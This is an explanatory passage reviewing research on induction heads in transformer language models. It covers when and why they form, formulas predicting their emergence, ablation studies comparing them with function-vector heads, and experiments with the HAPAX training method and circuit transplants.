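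One-layer models showed none of this. They formed no induction heads, their loss curve had no bump, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

Over 75 percent of the final token-loss difference appeared in this window, but Olsson and colleagues warn against crediting all of it to induction heads. They ruled out some other explanations, since no scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the transition and small models trained only on books went through it too. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, so they could match the timing only roughly. A bigger problem is that a model may first learn to combine its layers at this point. Other circuits besides induction heads could then form at the same time and cause part of the improvement.

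*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced what a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers learned over training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common phrases of several tokens. It next formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. Its predictions of late tokens improved as the induction heads formed.

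### Making induction possible in one layer

To go beyond matching dates, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would be easier to learn. In an ordinary transformer, the first-layer key at "Farrow" contains nothing about "Ismene", which is why induction needs a previous-token head. The modified models mix each key with the one before it:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\right) k_{j-1}$$

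Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.2$, 80 percent of the key at "Farrow" comes from the key of "Ismene". A first-layer head at the second "Ismene" can then attend to "Farrow" without needing a head in an earlier layer.

If induction heads are the main source of the improvement, one-layer models should now improve too, and deeper models might improve sooner. If induction is only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should still happen at the original time. One-layer models did improve, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. The paper doesn't present deeper models with this change.

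This is stronger evidence than the original coincidence because the researchers changed one feature of the network and otherwise trained it the same way. It also counts against the idea that the improvement comes from learning to combine layers in general, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer.

But the modification makes the previous token available to every head, so it could also help other mechanisms that use this information. The experiment also can't show that induction remains the main mechanism in a large model, which has room for many more circuits, or that the mechanism stays the same through the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

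### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts when induction heads appear. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters and added six Pythia models with up to 7 billion. For each model they plotted the highest prefix-matching score over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend as the point of emergence. Across 35 models, the number of training tokens at this point was about

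$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights) and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence.

With $C = 1{,}024$, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and about 410 million for a batch size of 512. The larger batch needs about nine times as much text but fewer updates, because each update uses 32 times as many tokens. Dividing $N$ by $BC$ gives about 2,800 updates for the smaller batch and 780 for the larger.

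The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size had no significant effect once the formula accounted for batch and context size, but every model above 350 million parameters came from the Pythia family and had the same batch and context size.

The formula doesn't hold for every training run. Olsson and colleagues used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. With those values, the formula gives roughly 370 million tokens, which is several times too early. Their contexts were four times as long as the longest used to fit the formula. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained. Either difference might explain the delay.

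### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where pairs of tokens seldom repeat. In longer contexts, selecting text with more repeated pairs made the heads develop faster and become stronger, but didn't make them start forming earlier.

The researchers then generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real web pages and controlled two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, followed by some other token. Reliability is how often the same token follows again. They trained 60 models on different combinations and found that induction heads form when reliability exceeds roughly

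$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1 this threshold is about 0.37, and at 0.9 it is about 0.16.

Whether induction heads form depends more on how reliably the same token follows a recurrence than on how often tokens recur. If 10 percent of tokens are recurrences and the same token follows 90 percent of the time, copying can predict 9 percent of the text. The total is also 9 percent if 90 percent are recurrences and the same token follows 10 percent of the time. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second. This makes sense because copying worsens the prediction when a different token follows. In the earlier example of a head that adds 4 to a logit, copying a token with an initial probability of 1 percent reduced the average loss only if that token followed more than about 11 percent of the time.

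Repetition alone was not enough. In fully artificial data where the current token had no other influence on the next one, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial induction.

Adding repetition to the training data does not necessarily make a model depend more on induction. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters and inserted short snippets into the natural text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot accuracy did not consistently improve. When they removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained on natural text alone. They conclude that the snippets spread induction over more heads, so that each mattered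 less. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows that a head can do induction, but researchers need a separate test to find out whether the model depends on it.

### Why formation is abrupt

Induction heads seem to appear suddenly because of how the parts of the circuit learn together, rather than because of a burst of unusually repetitive training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the examples that most promote induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the examples in a 100-step window during the transition.

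In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to classify, which showed the same character as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. The models soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, which is right half the time. Their accuracy stayed at this level for a long time, then rose quickly to nearly perfect as induction heads formed.

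To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. The change was still abrupt when they built in perfect attention to the previous token, but the loss fell smoothly from the beginning when they built in everything except copying. They traced the abruptness to three parts that must develop together: the previous-token head, query-key matching, and copying of the label to the output.

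A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this produces a delay. Let the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for how well each part works, and let the loss be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ were already 1, it would be 0.9, or ninety times faster. Each part learns slowly while the other two are still poor, and they speed one another up as they improve. Starting from 0.1, the loss takes about 8 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, then only another 1.4 to fall to 0.04.

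The three parts also respond to different properties of the data. More kinds of character delayed the matching, while more possible labels delayed the copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason that more labels delayed the copying. Spare heads made learning faster, but a network with a single head in its second layer still learned the task.

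Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, adds a reason why the model gets off the plateau at all. In this study, a small network saw eight items with their labels and had to label a ninth, with 32 labels to choose from. Reddy's simplified model also has three numbers. Here $a$ is the strength of attention to the previous token, $b$ is the strength of matching, and $c$ is how strongly the output favours labels that the network attends to. With $N = 8$ items, the attention score for the correct label is

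$$y = b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + N}$$

and the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the context is

$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N}$$

All three numbers start at zero, where changing $a$ or $b$ has no effect on $z$. But increasing $c$ helps immediately, because it favours the eight labels in the context over the other 24. This raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 without any matching. Once $c$ is above zero, increasing $b$ raises $z$, and once $b$ is also above zero, increasing $a$ does too. The fast phase therefore depends on what the model learns in the slow one.

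Reddy tested this by including every possible label in each sequence, which removed the benefit of the first step, guessing among the labels in the context. Only two of six networks then learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution. But in the Markov-chain experiments described earlier, the simple strategy of predicting from overall frequencies seemed to delay the formation of induction heads.

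These were small networks trained on artificial tasks. A language model can improve in many more ways before induction develops, so the same mechanism is plausible there but less certain.

### Why copying from the context can fade

A network that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to classify a character image that followed eight labelled ones. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes.

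To see which method the network used, the researchers tested it on familiar characters with new labels given only in the context. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, then declined while the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the network slowly got better at classifying characters that had no example in the context, which requires memorised labels. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

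Singh and colleagues suggest that training replaces copying with memorised labels because attention never gives all its weight to the correct match, so copying always leaves a small loss that memorisation can remove. They also found evidence that the two methods compete for space in the residual stream, since copying declined more slowly in networks with a wider stream. Penalising large weights in the MLP layers or the image encoder, where the network probably stores the labels, reduced the decline, while penalising only the attention weights did not.

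It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which Singh and colleagues did not test. Reddy saw no fading in a smaller network. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, fading took longer when there were more classes, and when a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in natural language. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* found that the in-context method persists if the example in the context is identical to the one the network has to classify.

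The result in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) may favour text, because the second "Ismene" is exactly the same token as the first. Text also contains much that no model can memorise in advance. A model can learn during training that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not the surname of a vet who first appears in the current document.

### Transplanting the circuit

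*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) tested what happens when a model has an induction circuit from the start. The researchers trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, which removed everything tied to particular tokens, and trained it again on different English text. After 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that had started from random weights, a difference in loss of about 0.22 nats per token.

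Little of the early advantage came from knowing English. After 10 million words of the second training, the best English donors had reduced perplexity by 45 percent, but German donors had reduced it by 35 percent and Turkish donors by 37 percent.

To find the source, the researchers copied parts of the English donor into a random model, then trained that model on 30 million words. They also did the reverse, randomizing the weights of those parts in the donor and keeping the rest. The circuit consisted of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer (layer 0).

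| Components | Head start recovered by copying them | Head start left after randomising them |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads need layer 0 because it supplies their inputs. Three layer-0 heads copy the current token into the residual stream, and the layer's MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position. A previous-token head builds its query and key from this vector, so the tokens themselves hardly affect its attention scores. The rotary position encoding then makes the score highest one position back. Setting the MLP's output to zero reduced one such head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03. When the output was instead replaced with its average, the attention was 1.00.

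The copied weights might still have contained some knowledge of language, so the researchers also built a circuit by hand, using measurements of how the donor's circuit behaved but none of its weights. A randomly initialized model with this circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5 after training on 30 million words, slightly better than the full donor. The circuit's function is therefore enough to produce the whole head start at that point.

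In runs of 100 million words, the donor's head start peaked while only the donor had induction heads, then shrank as the random model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. For batches of eight sequences of 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form after about 38 million tokens, or 27 million words, which is consistent with this timing. After 300 million words, the donor's perplexity was about 1 percent lower than the random model's, a difference within the variation between runs.

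A donor trained on sequences of brackets instead of language formed no induction heads, and it gave its recipient a much smaller early advantage. But the recipient was still about 3 percent ahead after 300 million words, so something other than induction must have given it a more lasting benefit.

The transplant is strong evidence that an induction circuit lowers the loss early in training, at least in this architecture. But the study measured perplexity over all positions together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from later tokens.

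## How much of the improvement each circuit explains

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most of the fall in loss at later tokens in large transformers. Their hypothesis includes both exact copying and circuits with a similar mechanism that find a passage roughly like the current one and promote something like what followed it. Later tests have mostly identified induction heads by how well they match random tokens exactly, so these tests may miss some of the heads the hypothesis covers.

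### Ablations in small models

The strongest evidence came from models with one to six layers. Olsson and colleagues removed one attention head at a time and used 10,000 texts to measure how much each removal changed the token-loss difference, which is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. In models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference from the start of the early transition to the end of training.

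Each ablation removed a head but kept the attention weights of all later heads as they were in the intact model. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where a later head attends, so this method misses that contribution and attributes the circuit's whole effect to the induction head at its end.

Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because, with attention weights held fixed and apart from a final rescaling, the logits are a sum:

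$$z_t = W_U\, e(x_t) + \text{terms from the attention heads}$$

Without MLP layers, removing a head only subtracts its terms. With them, removing a head may also disturb the input of an MLP unit that does not depend on the head's information, which makes the head seem more important than it is. A unit may also use two heads but work reasonably well with either, which hides the importance of both. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others, and Olsson and colleagues could not explain why.

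They did not run these ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more heads to remove and each test costs more, so they estimated that the total cost grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. At that rate, a model ten times larger costs about 21 times as much to test. They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
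|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the hypothesis was therefore partly an extrapolation. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that, in models above some size, other circuits that form during the same transition together contribute more to the improvement than induction heads do.

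### Support from few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. They measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar", so guessing would be right half the time. Llama reached 91.3 percent with ten examples. Accuracy fell to 59.7 percent when they took the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9 percent.

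A second experiment left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3 percent, a drop about four fifths as large as the one caused by removing the heads. Most of the damage from removing them on this task therefore came from losing the induction pattern. On ordinary language tasks, removing the heads brought few-shot accuracy close to what the models achieved without examples.

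These results show that induction heads matter for some few-shot tasks in models of this size. But "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt, which makes matching and copying especially useful. Some of the removed heads may have had a second function, such as encoding the task.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested this possibility in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task a prompt's examples demonstrate. They evaluated the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to identify the function-vector heads, with ten examples in each prompt. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with an average.

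At first, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads caused the larger drop. Removing more heads made the two effects more alike, partly because the two lists increasingly contained the same heads. A repeat of the test controlled for this overlap: it spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when removing function-vector heads.

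With this control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier work, including Crosbie and Shutova's, had credited induction heads with effects that came from heads of both kinds. This probably explains part but not all of the earlier result, because blocking only the induction pattern had also reduced accuracy on the letter task.

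Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of varied documents. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the margin shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had also used the token-loss difference, and Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason the two sets of findings seem to conflict.

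In models below 160 million parameters, however, Yin and Steinhardt found that neither kind of ablation affected the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found their clearest effects in small models. The two studies differed in their models, their methods of removing heads and their rules for which heads to spare. No experiment has established which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

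### Training without a reward for copying

Ablating a trained model can't show what it would have learned if induction had never been useful. To study this, Sahin and colleagues trained models with HAPAX, a method that ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair of tokens already in the context. In the vet passage, the second time "Farrow" follows "Ismene", it would add nothing to the loss, but the model would still process it as part of the text.

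One study trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained normally, while the other, called HAPAX, received no loss signal on the 31.7 percent of tokens that copying could predict. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. A further run showed that this was not just the effect of less training signal. After 5,000 steps, a model with the same number of tokens masked at random repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for HAPAX.

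The HAPAX model still learned tasks that require a new answer. Over 34 such tasks with five examples each, its average accuracy was 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. It was better at naming capitals (42.3 against 29.6 percent) and at forming the past tense (78.2 against 55.3 percent). For two models with 2.8 billion parameters, the averages were again close, at 25.2 percent for HAPAX and 23.0 percent for ordinary training.

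Some tasks have so few possible labels that the right answer can still appear in the examples by chance. When Sahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. This test favours a model that avoids copying, because any answer copied from the prompt is now wrong. On judging the sentiment of sentences, for instance, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent. The tasks on capitals and past tenses are more informative because their answers rarely repeat anyway.

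### What happened to the token-loss difference

Measured on all tokens, the ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had seen, while the HAPAX model's got worse. In two repeat runs with other random seeds, the ordinary model's difference settled at about 0.42 nats, while the HAPAX model's fell below zero, meaning the HAPAX model predicted token 500 less well than token 50.

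Sahin and colleagues then used only texts in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. On these texts, the token-loss difference rose gradually in both models and did not differ significantly between them. So the sudden jump in the ordinary measure comes mostly from tokens that copying can predict, while a slower improvement on other tokens can develop with much less copying.

Copying can dominate the measure because copyable tokens become more common as the context grows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they are 20 percent of tokens at position 50 and 36 percent at position 500. A model has a loss of 1.0 nat on copyable tokens and 3.5 nats on all others, at both positions. Then

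$$L(50) - L(500) = (0.36 - 0.20) \times (3.5 - 1.0) = 0.40$$

Neither kind of token has become easier with position. The average loss falls because easy tokens make up more of the text.

If the model instead has a loss of 4.5 nats on copyable tokens, the same calculation gives −0.16. Something like this probably explains the HAPAX model's negative score. Its training used only positions where repeating an earlier continuation would have been wrong, which discouraged copying. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that induction would promote, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model that simply lacked induction heads would probably do better, so the gap between the HAPAX model and the ordinary one overstates what induction adds.

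HAPAX also did not remove induction completely. One head still had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the ordinary model. The experiment shows that few-shot learning of new answers can happen without the usual abrupt transition, but leaves open whether it can happen without any induction heads.

### The stricter version

A model could also learn to copy from pairs whose tokens are similar but not identical. For example, "National" with and without a space before it are different tokens with similar embeddings. A stricter version of HAPAX masked these pairs as well as exact ones, which removed 52.5 percent of tokens from the loss and cut repetition accuracy by 89 percent.

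Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent, about half the ordinary model's. Translation accuracy rose from 4.3 to 7.9 percent, but accuracy on past tenses fell from 55.3 to 38.9 percent. On texts where only exact copying was impossible, the token-loss difference was worse than in the other two models. It rose during training only when the researchers also excluded tokens predictable by copying from a similar token.

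Approximate copying may matter for learning new answers, as the broad form of the 2022 hypothesis would predict. Or the model may have lost too much useful training, since the similarity threshold was low enough to mask many tokens that copying would not have helped with. The random-masking control matched only the milder version, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Damage at each position

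Kapl and colleagues (October 2026) measured how removing heads affects loss all the way to token 4,096. They compared three models, which trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order:

- The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start and about 3 billion parameters.
- The depth-grown model began with four layers. Eight times during training, the researchers duplicated its four middle layers, until it also had 36. The copies then trained independently.
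- The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran eight of them twice.

Duplicating layers also duplicated induction heads. At the end of training, 10 of the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the depth-grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers. Both were already strong before the first duplication. In the looped model, strong induction heads appeared in both passes through the shared layers.

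The depth-grown model predicted early tokens less well than the dense model, caught up around token 1,000, and did better after that. Its poor start therefore explains only part of its larger improvement.

Kapl and colleagues used the same control as Yin and Steinhardt in their ablations and found the same pattern in all three models. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the depth-grown and looped models than in the dense one.

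They then removed 9 percent of heads and plotted the increase in loss at each position. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage early in the text than removing induction heads, but this damage largely levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the depth-grown and looped models it eventually became larger. In the dense model, removing function-vector heads did more damage even for late tokens.

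Each design had only one training run, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. Induction damage grew with position in all three models, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

### How equal damage cancels out

It may seem contradictory that function-vector heads matter more for late tokens in the dense model while induction heads matter more for its token-loss difference. Let $\delta(t)$ be the increase in loss at position $t$ after an ablation. The token-loss difference then changes by

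$$\big[L(50) + \delta(50)\big] - \big[L(500) + \delta(500)\big] - \big[L(50) - L(500)\big] = \delta(50) - \delta(500)$$

Damage that is equal at both positions cancels out. The following numbers are invented, but they have the same pattern as the dense model:

| Heads removed | Added loss at token 50 | Added loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
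| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Removing the function-vector heads hardly changes the measured improvement from token 50 to token 500, because it does almost as much harm at token 50 as at token 500. An ablation that does more harm at token 50 than at token 500 makes this measured improvement larger, as happened in Olsson and colleagues' tests on other heads.

The heads that help predict late tokens are therefore not necessarily the ones that make late tokens easier to predict than earlier ones. A head may use the context even if ablating it does constant damage across positions. For example, a head that identifies the language or format of a text may have enough evidence by token 50 and be equally useful at every later position. A head that doesn't depend on distant text at all could produce the same ablation curve.

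### Why the shares remain uncertain

The shares of the improvement that circuits such as induction heads and function-vector heads explain need not add up to 100 percent when each is measured by removing the circuit. Suppose two heads together produce an improvement of 0.4 nats. If either head can produce all of it alone, removing just one has no effect, and the improvement disappears only when both are removed. If the improvement needs both heads, removing either one eliminates all 0.4 nats, so the two separate effects add up to twice the total.

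Backup heads make the first case more likely. Removing many heads at once reduces this problem, but another kind of head may still take over, as in the word-copying tests by Feucht and colleagues. Loss on natural text may therefore rise only a little when induction heads are removed, even if they normally contribute a lot to prediction. After Saanum and colleagues removed every induction head they had identified, the largest of their three models (3 billion parameters) still predicted artificial sequences better than chance, though much worse than before.

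Substitutes can also develop during training. Before settling on HAPAX, Sahin and colleagues tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads, but the model still learned to copy by reading the information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting the weights of any head that became a strong induction head in a model with 160 million parameters. That model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

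Sorting heads into types is another source of uncertainty. The control in the two comparisons spares only the top 2 percent of the other type, which is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024. Both ablations therefore remove a head that ranks 30th on both scores once they cover 3 percent of heads. Both spare a head near the top on both scores, so neither measures its contribution.

A head's type can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had been strong induction heads earlier in training, but none of the final induction heads had been function-vector heads. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, or that some heads implement both mechanisms. If induction does help, ablating heads in the trained model would not measure that help. The HAPAX result suggests that function-vector heads can develop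 without strong induction heads.

Concept-copying heads are a further complication because neither ranking tests for them. If a function-vector ablation happens to remove one, the damage is treated as evidence against induction, even though the broad hypothesis could cover that head.

The measured effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. Olsson and colleagues used zeros and kept later attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt used average outputs from their few-shot tasks, and Kapl and colleagues used averages from natural text when they measured loss. An average from few-shot prompts may carry traces of those prompts into ordinary prose, which could itself affect the loss. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their tests of few-shot accuracy with zeros and with the outputs of other heads and reached the same conclusion, but they did not measure the token-loss difference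 in those checks.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of results for bigger models. The largest models in these ablations, which measured token-loss difference, had about 7 billion parameters, and the advantage of induction heads over function-vector heads on that measure was already shrinking as models grew. In larger models, that advantage might level off, or function-vector heads might overtake induction heads. Factors other than size also matter. Kapl and colleagues found that models of the same depth, trained on the same text, relied on induction heads to different degrees depending on how they reused their layers.
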